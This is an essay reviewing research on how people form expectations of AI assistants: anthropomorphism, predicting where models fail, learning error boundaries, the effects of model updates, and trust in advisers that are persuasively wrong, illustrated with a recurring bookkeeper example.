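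In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them nonsensical answers, and then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or had regularly used language models took the nonsense for an error, while novices thought the model was doing it of its own accord. Their picture of ChatGPT could change abruptly from something soothing and polite to an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

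If the bookkeeper sees an error, she will probably start a new chat and expect the trouble to be gone, but if she sees a deliberate act, she will look for a motive and expect it to last. When thinking of the software as a person didn't help predict what it would do, the experienced users had a second model to use and the novices had none. This fits Epley and colleagues' account, in which people correct the human template only if they know something better.

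With 20 interviews, Rapp and colleagues can't show how common either reaction is. They also didn't assign participants to be experienced or inexperienced, so people who are comfortable with machines may use them more and be harder to frighten. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, too. If current assistants produce outright nonsense less often, newcomers will see less of it but get less practice at interpreting it.

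A language model usually goes through the same steps when it writes nonsense as when it writes sense. Nothing has broken in the way a disk or a cable breaks, so "error" isn't quite the right word either. The experienced users' interpretation is calmer and probably more useful, but it doesn't help them predict when the next nonsensical answer will come.

### People who take others' perspectives

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give a good reason to doubt that treating a machine as if it had a mind is a bad habit, even though the evidence so far makes it look like one. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with the help of a language model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions covered maths, physics and moral reasoning, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*. People working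 alone got about 56% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone.

Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether being good at such questions and being good at answering them with AI are the same ability. Raw scores can't settle this, because one person may have had easier questions than another. They therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, with one ability for working alone (θ), another for working with AI (κ) and a difficulty for each question (b), such a model looks like this:

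chance of a right answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

chance of a right answer with AI = 1 / (1 + e^(b − κ))

Two people with the same ability alone (θ = 0) each have a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty b = 0. If their ability with AI (κ) is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, their chances with AI are 62% and 82%. If people's ability with AI followed from their ability alone, a model with a single ability would describe the data just as well. Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities were distinct but related. The people who were best alone still did best with AI, although weaker people gained more.

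On average, Llama raised people's performance by 23 percentage points and GPT-4o raised it by 29. People scored 56% alone, so these gains imply combined scores of about 79% and 85%, both better than GPT-4o by itself. The combined scores are rough because the gains are estimates adjusted for difficulty and ability. They are also unusually high. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, beat the better of the two alone.

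The result with Llama is especially odd. If Llama's mistakes were independent of the person's, and the person always knew which of them was right, the pair would fail only when both were wrong. That happens in 0.44 × 0.61 = 27% of cases, so they would get 73% right. If the true figure is near 79%, choosing well between two answers can't explain it. Perhaps the conversations produced answers that neither would have found alone, or Llama does better in a conversation than in a standard test. *ChatBench*, a Microsoft dataset of 7,336 conversations on the same three subjects, also suggests that the conversation matters, because a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

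Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring other people's perspectives and adapting to them did better with AI, but no better alone. If these people had simply been cleverer or tried harder, they should have done better alone too. They could still have been better writers, since writing well would help only when they had an AI to write to.

### Predicting the machine or informing it

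Riedl explained this result to Northeastern University by saying that a good theory of mind is "somehow reflected in how I prompt it", and that the AI then writes a better answer. This is a more modest claim than saying that people with this ability predict the machine well. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" and left out the question. Others wrote that they weren't good at maths and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old.

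*Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a company's blog post about the research, reports that the researchers measured perspective-taking from participants' messages to the AI. This fits another of their findings, that the AI's answers improved at moments when a user took its perspective more, because a questionnaire filled in once couldn't detect such changes. But if the messages are the measure, people who score well are by definition people who write messages that give the AI the information it needs.

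A user who leaves out the question has failed to predict what information the model will have. She can avoid this mistake by correctly judging what the model has been given, without having any idea where it will go wrong. The blog post also lists challenges such as "Could you be wrong about this?" among the signs of good perspective-taking, but a user can ask that after every answer without foreseeing any mistakes. A direct test would have people predict, before each reply, whether it will be right, and then check whether the good perspective-takers predict better.

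Both models are now old, and current ones would answer most such questions correctly on their own. A person using a current model can add little beyond passing on the question properly and accepting the answer, so perspective-taking might matter less on test questions. It could still matter a great deal in an office, where much of the information the assistant needs is known only to the people who work there.

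### Where the human template works

Riedl concludes that "There's no special AI skill", only ordinary soft skills. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, comes close to the opposite view, arguing that a theory of the machine's mind does not reduce to ordinary human theory of mind. But it also cites evidence, supporting Riedl, that sensitivity to others' emotions predicts success in creative work with both AI and people. The two positions are compatible if they concern different tasks.

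Thinking of the assistant as a person works well when phrasing a request. Dennett described predicting an agent from its goals and information. This is hard when both are unknown, but a user who writes a request supplies much of both. The bookkeeper can imagine handing the 212 invoices to a new colleague. She would have to say what counts as overdue, as of which date, and whether to include partly paid invoices. The assistant needs the same details, and it learned from text that people wrote for other people, so an explanation that would help a colleague will usually help the assistant.

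A bookkeeper expects a colleague to take more care over figures that go to the tax office, because the colleague would have to answer for a mistake. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* points out that an AI agent may have no stakes in the outcome and face no accountability, while the person who uses it often remains answerable. An AI assistant may well write as carefully as the colleague would, but the bookkeeper can't infer from the importance of the figures that the assistant has checked them.

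People adjust their expectations of human ability when they apply them to machines. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expected AI to perform better on average than other people, and more consistently across types of problem. Someone who expects this consistency will take one good answer as a reason to trust the next, even on a different subject. If she expected the assistant to perform like a person, she would expect it to have weak subjects, though she might well guess the wrong ones.

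Imagining a colleague therefore helps the bookkeeper write her request, but she has to count some of the invoices herself to check the total. This kind of checking may also help people and AI work better together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* compared earlier experiments and found that people and AI tended to perform better together when participants learned afterwards how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence for this was tentative.

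## Guessing what a system can do from a few answers

Users can't test an assistant on every job they might give it, so they try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. The bookkeeper does this when she judges from its answer about a circular reference whether it can count invoices. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people revise their beliefs about a system's other answers after seeing one.

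### Beliefs decide which questions a model gets

Before a user has seen a model f do anything, she has a belief about how likely it is to answer question x correctly. Vafa and colleagues write this belief as b(x|f). After she sees the model's answer to another question, x′, her belief about x becomes b(x|x′,f). For the bookkeeper, x′ is the question about the circular reference and x is the question about the count of invoices.

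These beliefs matter because people put questions to a model when they expect good answers. Let t(x,f(x)) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(x|f) be the share of x among the questions people choose to ask it. The model's performance in use is then

performance in use = Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x,f(x))

An ordinary benchmark uses the same formula, except that its designers fix the mix of questions in advance. A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and more, can't score lower on a fixed test. It can still do worse in use, because people may ask the two models different questions.

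Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user, who notices this, gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but always fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user decides that it can do all mathematics and uses it equally for arithmetic and both kinds of calculus.

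arithmetic only: 1 × 1 = 100%

all three subjects: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = 67%

The lower score doesn't show which model is more useful. Out of 300 questions, 100 in each subject, the more capable model gives its user 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The simple model's user gets 100 right answers and has to do the other 200 questions herself. If a right answer saves one unit of work and a wrong one adds c units, the capable model saves 200 − 100c units and the simple one saves 100. The capable model is the worse choice only if c is greater than 1, which it may well be for a tax return.

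### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalize. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

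In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimates, so Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function sparse. To get more cases in which people did change their estimates, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would have that effect, and showed participants more of those pairs.

People's guesses followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that considered only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model correctly answers an easy question about colours, people learn little about how well it knows chemistry, but if it gets the colours wrong, they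 expect it to do worse at chemistry too, which would be the right inference about a person.

### Why GPT-4 scored worst when mistakes were costly

Vafa and colleagues then gave questions to eight language models and compared the answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Their score rewards high expectations when the answer is right and low expectations when it is wrong:

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

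Here b is the belief, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is how much more the wrong answers count. A user who weighs mistakes this way should rely on the model only if she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The final result is the total divided by its highest possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1.

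GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, below even the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. People see them answer some questions well and then expect too much of them on others.

This conclusion needs some care. When α is 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. The figure for Alpaca differs by only about one percentage point, which could be chance, since the researchers used only 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible value also removes the effect of how many mistakes a model makes, so GPT-4's score at this threshold doesn't reflect that it makes fewer. There is stronger evidence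 that one answer gave people little idea of where either model would fail.

### Why an easy mistake counts against a person

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people make these guesses by assuming that whoever they are judging has a certain level of ability and that each task has a certain difficulty. More able people succeed more often, and everyone succeeds less often at harder tasks. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, because able people rarely fail it, and succeeding at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability.

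Failing an easy problem can be much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. In the simple formula from item response theory, the method Riedl and Weidmann used, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a strong student has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0. On an easy problem (difficulty −2), the strong student fails 1.8% of the time and the weak one 11.9%. If a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak and then sees him fail this problem, the chance that he is strong falls to 1.8 / (1.8 + 11.9) = 13%. On a hard problem (difficulty 2), the strong student fails 50% of the time and the weak one 88%, so a failure lowers the chance that he is strong only to 36%.

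If a strong machine solves 90% of all problems and a weak one 60%, regardless of how hard people find them, the same calculation gives different results.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the student is strong | Chance that the machine is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy problem | 13% | 20% |
| Fails the hard problem | 36% | 20% |
| Solves the easy problem | 53% | 60% |
| Solves the hard problem | 81% | 60% |

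For this machine, a mistake in simple addition is no worse a sign than a mistake in algebra. Someone who treats it as worse is engaging in what Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for the machine too. They allow for degrees of it:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

If λ is 1, the user goes entirely by what people find hard, and if it is 0, she doesn't project at all.

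### 414 mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems in August 2023, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. It failed at about one in five of both the easiest and the hardest problems.

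The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every ten percentage points harder a problem was for people, participants lowered their predictions by 6.7 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT around a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

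Participants' belief that ChatGPT was better at mathematics may explain why they seemed to project only half as much difficulty onto it as onto a person, since anyone good at mathematics has less trouble with hard problems. Among the tenth of participants who had the highest expectations of other people, predictions for other people fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Seeing one of ChatGPT's answers also changed people's expectations in the way the ability model predicts. Expectations rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved a problem that 87% of people fail than when it solved one that 7% fail. The corresponding difference after failures was only about 5 points, so the evidence here that easy mistakes count more against ChatGPT is weaker than the evidence that hard successes count more in its favor.

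### All or nothing

A user who fully projects human difficulty onto a machine assumes that problems harder for people are also harder for the machine. When it beats people at hard problems, she infers that it must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that such a user will give the machine either all of the work or none of it, even when dividing the work between the machine and people would give the best results.

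In one experiment, people solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a person or the AI, saw each result, and then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. Assigning the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI should produce 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

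Fifty-nine participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 worked with an AI presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share of the Morgan group chose the best division of work (55%, compared with 73%).

The black box also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, which alone could make them give it less work, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for expectations. The improvement in decisions is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced full adoption but didn't lead more people to choose the best division of work. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that these participants hadn't realised which problems people found hard, so they told the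 next group which problems came from grade school and which from high school. Their explanation may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People also project onto a system their sense of which mistakes are understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey looks for the prepared question that best matches the user's and shows the answer to that question. The website's staff have checked these answers, so when Dewey fails, it gives good advice about a different question.

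The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, and the last two contained useless answers. One group saw fairly reasonable mistakes. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as a reply to the car seat question that discussed the best brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

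Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger after the strange mistakes. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after the reasonable mistakes and 39% after the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second used Dewey.

Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, so the strange ones didn't mean that its other answers were any worse, but the parents couldn't have known that. If chatbots that make strange mistakes are usually worse overall, it is reasonable to avoid one after it makes a strange mistake. The experiment can't show whether such chatbots are usually worse, because it compared mistakes by only one chatbot.

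### The jagged frontier

Misjudging what a model can do also affects skilled people at work. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which management consultants had access to GPT-4. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". GPT-4 is an old model and the frontier has moved since, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks to avoid today.

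People's abilities are uneven too. A good accountant may be hopeless at writing letters. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people monitor their own performance and can make up for their weaknesses, like a student who works harder after a bad mark. It argues that we have poor intuitions about how current AI will do from one task to the next because it lacks such abilities.

Human skills also tend to build on each other. A pupil usually learns to add before learning anything that depends on adding, so if they can do the harder task, it makes sense to infer that they can add. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small artificial network for which this inference fails. The network learned to make predictions that depended partly on sums, but it learned the sums only patchily, which explained some of its wrong predictions. Large language models may not learn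 in the same way, but the example shows how software could do well at a task without having mastered one of its parts.

### Do machines fail where people would?

How hard a question seems to people can still help predict whether a model will get it right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. The harder people expected a question to be, the more often the models got it wrong. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's finding about ChatGPT, but Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, with additions of up to 100 digits. The trend may be too weak to notice in school mathematics.

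Zhou and colleagues found hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking a model's answers. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still got some very simple ones wrong. The later models declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead, and people asked to judge the answers often accepted wrong ones.

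None of those models used the lengthy reasoning or outside tools that many current systems use. Measurements of newer models show a partial match between what is hard for them and what is hard for people. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between people's scores and GPT-5's was 0.47, where 1 means the tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for both and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With only 19 combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.75.

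In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily found words like "data" and "papa", which the models missed more than 92% of the time. The models also seemed to agree with each other about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* likewise reports that different families of models made identical errors on the hardest questions, although their overall accuracy was close to perfect. So models may share a pattern of errors that people don't. A second assistant may therefore be a poor check on the first, because it may make the same mistake.

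Even tasks that look the same to a user can give different results. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models with instructions that differed only slightly. On instructions about word count, such as a request for a 25-word poem, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% when the measure required consistent success across these variations. The score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83% to 40%. GPT-5 was much more consistent, but a user who saw it follow one instruction still couldn't be sure it would follow a slightly different one.

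Some weaknesses in AI systems disappear quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a test made up of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Systems have since become far better at puzzles of this kind.

### Fewer errors, but where?

Greater accuracy may not make a model's remaining errors easier to predict. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The model is reliable near a pylon but not in the middle of a long gap. Suppose gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is over the long ones, so the average gap a walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With twice as many pylons, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but 80% of the walk is still over the long gaps, and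 the walker still can't see where they are.

This is a theoretical model, and its result depends on new pylons shortening all the gaps by the same proportion. If developers filled the longest gaps first, the bridge would become both safer and more even.

In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave language models 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. One answer is "advocaat", which means "lawyer" and is also a drink and the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers tried each puzzle.

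| How many of the three people solved it | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

By these figures, GPT-4.1 made about 82 errors in 200 puzzles, and Sol made about 22 at its highest reasoning setting. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved account for 36% of GPT-4.1's errors and 53% of Sol's. On this test, the better model's errors were more concentrated where people also had trouble, whereas Zhou and colleagues' results for older models might suggest the opposite. The test covers only one kind of puzzle, and three people give a rough measure of difficulty.

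Yet how hard people find a puzzle became less useful for predicting individual answers. Someone who always expected GPT-4.1 to succeed would be right 59% of the time, or 67% if she expected it to fail on the 43 puzzles that are hardest for people. Someone who always expected Sol to succeed would be right 89% of the time. Knowing which puzzles people find hard can't improve on that, because Sol solves most of those too.

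She can still decide which answers to check by how hard people find the puzzles. She would find an error in about one in four of Sol's answers to the 43 hardest puzzles, compared with one in 21 for the easiest. Checking these answers is also fairly easy, since she only has to see whether the word fits all three clues, whereas the bookkeeper can check a count of invoices only by counting them.

The bookkeeper would probably check all her assistant's work if it made mistakes in one job out of five. If a better assistant made mistakes in one job out of fifty, and she had no idea which, she would have to check about fifty jobs to find one error and might reasonably give up checking. Over a thousand jobs, she could correct all 200 of the first assistant's errors, but the second's 20 would stay in the books. The second assistant may still be worth having because it saves her a thousand checks,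 but that depends on how much the 20 errors cost.

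## Learning from a machine's errors

If the bookkeeper keeps checking the assistant's work each week, she may notice that it miscounts invoices whenever a list includes part payments. From then on, she only needs to check those lists. She has learned part of the assistant's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Experience can correct a user's wrong picture of a machine in this way, but only if the user finds out about the errors and can spot a pattern in them.

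### A game about when to trust Marvin

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Players judged whether objects on an assembly line, such as a small red circle or a large blue square, were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A player who accepted it won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing, to reflect the time it takes to do a job yourself. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so the only thing players could learn was when to trust Marvin.

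Blind trust doesn't pay in this game. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts every verdict earns on average

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object

and so does a player who never accepts one. Someone who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents.

Players got closer to the best possible score over the rounds. Bansal and colleagues follow one player whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped accepting Marvin's answers for those. She then lost money on small blue circles several times before she learned to override Marvin on them too. She made one more mistake on a small red circle, and only then seems to have realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before the 45th object.

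Players scored lower when Marvin failed in two separate regions, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed in only one. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more visible features, probably because each extra feature adds possible explanations for an error. If every feature has two values and Marvin fails on one pair of values from different features, there are 12 possible pairs with three features and 180 with ten.

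A longer rule doesn't always lower scores, though. For a given number of visible features, scores rose when the region was narrower, for instance small red squares instead of all red squares. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. But in a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), they report that people find rules with fewer features easier to learn, so the higher scores may not mean that players had learned the narrower rule better.

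The experiments probably overstate how well people learn. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't really playing. Some of those dropped may have been trying and failing.

### Errors without a clean boundary

In these games, Marvin was always wrong inside the region and always right outside it. Errors in real software rarely follow such a clear rule. A language model's output is partly random, and even when an error has a definite cause, the user may not be able to see it.

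Bansal and colleagues therefore also tried a Marvin that was sometimes right inside the region. Players still improved when it was wrong there 85% or 70% of the time and never wrong anywhere else, but they found it harder to learn when to trust it. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, players hardly improved, and only about half made the better choice, however long they played.

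Money may be part of the reason. Outside the region, accepting a verdict now earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, down from 4. A player who computed everything gave up very little, so some players may have known where Marvin was more reliable and still decided accepting its verdicts wasn't worth the risk. Scattered errors are also misleading, because a player who loses 16 cents on a large blue square will look for a reason that doesn't exist.

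Researchers have seldom compared different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. One exception is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to make diagrams. The researchers made the AI fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when they had seen more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that mistakes on easy tasks count for more, but their evidence for this was also weak.

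### Updates that undo what people have learned

Even if a user has learned the boundary well, an update can move it. In their companion paper, Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the predictions have improved overall.

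To test this, Bansal and colleagues had players judge 150 objects and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after the first 75. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had judged correctly before, and they scored lower than players whose Marvin hadn't improved.

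Scores settled again once players had learned the new boundary, so the harm came from the transition. High stakes also made that transition expensive. A player who knows the boundary perfectly earns 3.2 cents per object when Marvin is right 80% of the time and 3.4 cents when it is right 85% of the time. The improvement is worth 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, but she loses 16 cents if she wrongly trusts Marvin just once. If mistakes cost less, or the game lasted longer, players could well earn more with the more accurate version.

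Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but their formula can still give a high score when the system is accurate. Suppose the doctor has 100 patients. The old version gets 95 of them right, and the new version gets 98 right, but its two errors are both on patients the old version got right. Both errors are new, but the score is 93/95, or about 0.98. So an update can have a very high score and still leave the doctor with no idea where the remaining errors are.

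Compatibility scores on real data were much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, giving the first model in each pair 200 examples and the second 5,000. In every pair, the second model made better predictions overall, but it failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the first had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a very large change, so smaller updates may disrupt less.

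Developers can reduce the disruption. During training, a program adjusts the model to lower a penalty for its errors, and normally the penalty ignores what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a term for this:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. The researchers found that developers could make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy, but that very high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

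### How little a run of good answers proves

A more accurate system gives its users fewer errors to learn from. Marvin was wrong about one object in five, so a player saw about 15 errors in the first 75 rounds. If it had been right 98% of the time, she would have seen one or two. She couldn't tell from a single error on a small red circle whether the size, colour or shape had caused it.

It takes a while even to find out how often a system is wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know whether her assistant is right 90% of the time or only 80%, and the first ten answers she checks are all correct. If its errors are independent, the chance of such a run is

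right 90% of the time: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

right 80% of the time: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

The better assistant is only about three times as likely as the worse one to produce this run. If she thought both equally likely beforehand, there is still almost one chance in four that she has the worse one. She would need 26 correct answers in a row to get the odds above twenty to one.

A user learns more about an assistant's reliability from a wrong answer than from a right one. Suppose she is trying to work out whether an assistant is right 90% or 80% of the time. A wrong answer is twice as likely from the worse assistant, while a right answer is only 1.125 times as likely from the better one, so it takes about six right answers to offset one wrong answer. But she has to see an error to learn from it, and an assistant that makes a mistake in one job out of fifty, on average, has a 36% chance of completing fifty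 jobs without any.

### Telling people where a system fails

Users learn about a system's errors slowly from experience, so developers could tell them about the errors already known. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people were told how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could improve the joint results of people and AI. How much they helped depended on how obvious the AI's failures were without them, and on whether people could correct an answer they knew was wrong. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

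Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM’s Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people a language model's failure patterns. Afterwards, people were better at anticipating when the model was likely to be wrong, but people and model together were no more accurate. The bookkeeper might have the same experience, because even if she knows that the assistant miscounts lists with part payments, she still has to count those lists correctly herself. Automatic methods for finding failure patterns also had mixed results in the study, so developers may not have reliable patterns to teach.

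### Five conversations with an adviser

Marvin's players found out immediately whether Marvin was right. People who ask an assistant for advice often find out much later or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had chosen, even if it was false. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the participant,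 and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. Both experiments ended with a question the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It ended with the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on it. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth recruited people online and gave 263 of them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser.

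| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are the shares of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question. When people got feedback, they relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser even persuaded more people than the always-right one, 48% against 38%, but those two groups had only 97 people in total and the gap could easily be due to chance.

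Learning which adviser to trust didn't help people recognise a false answer. In the third experiment, 67% of those whose adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, though participants had been 95% confident in these answers on average. Learning from the adviser's good record had made them more vulnerable to its first mistake. A bad record didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, which someone guessing at random would be only one time in 16.

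People without feedback noticed some of the false claims. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had heard only falsehoods were no warier of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

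People's ability to resist falsehoods also depended on how confident they were. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a participant who was 90% confident was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, as the bookkeeper does when she asks for a count, so the smaller difference will often apply.

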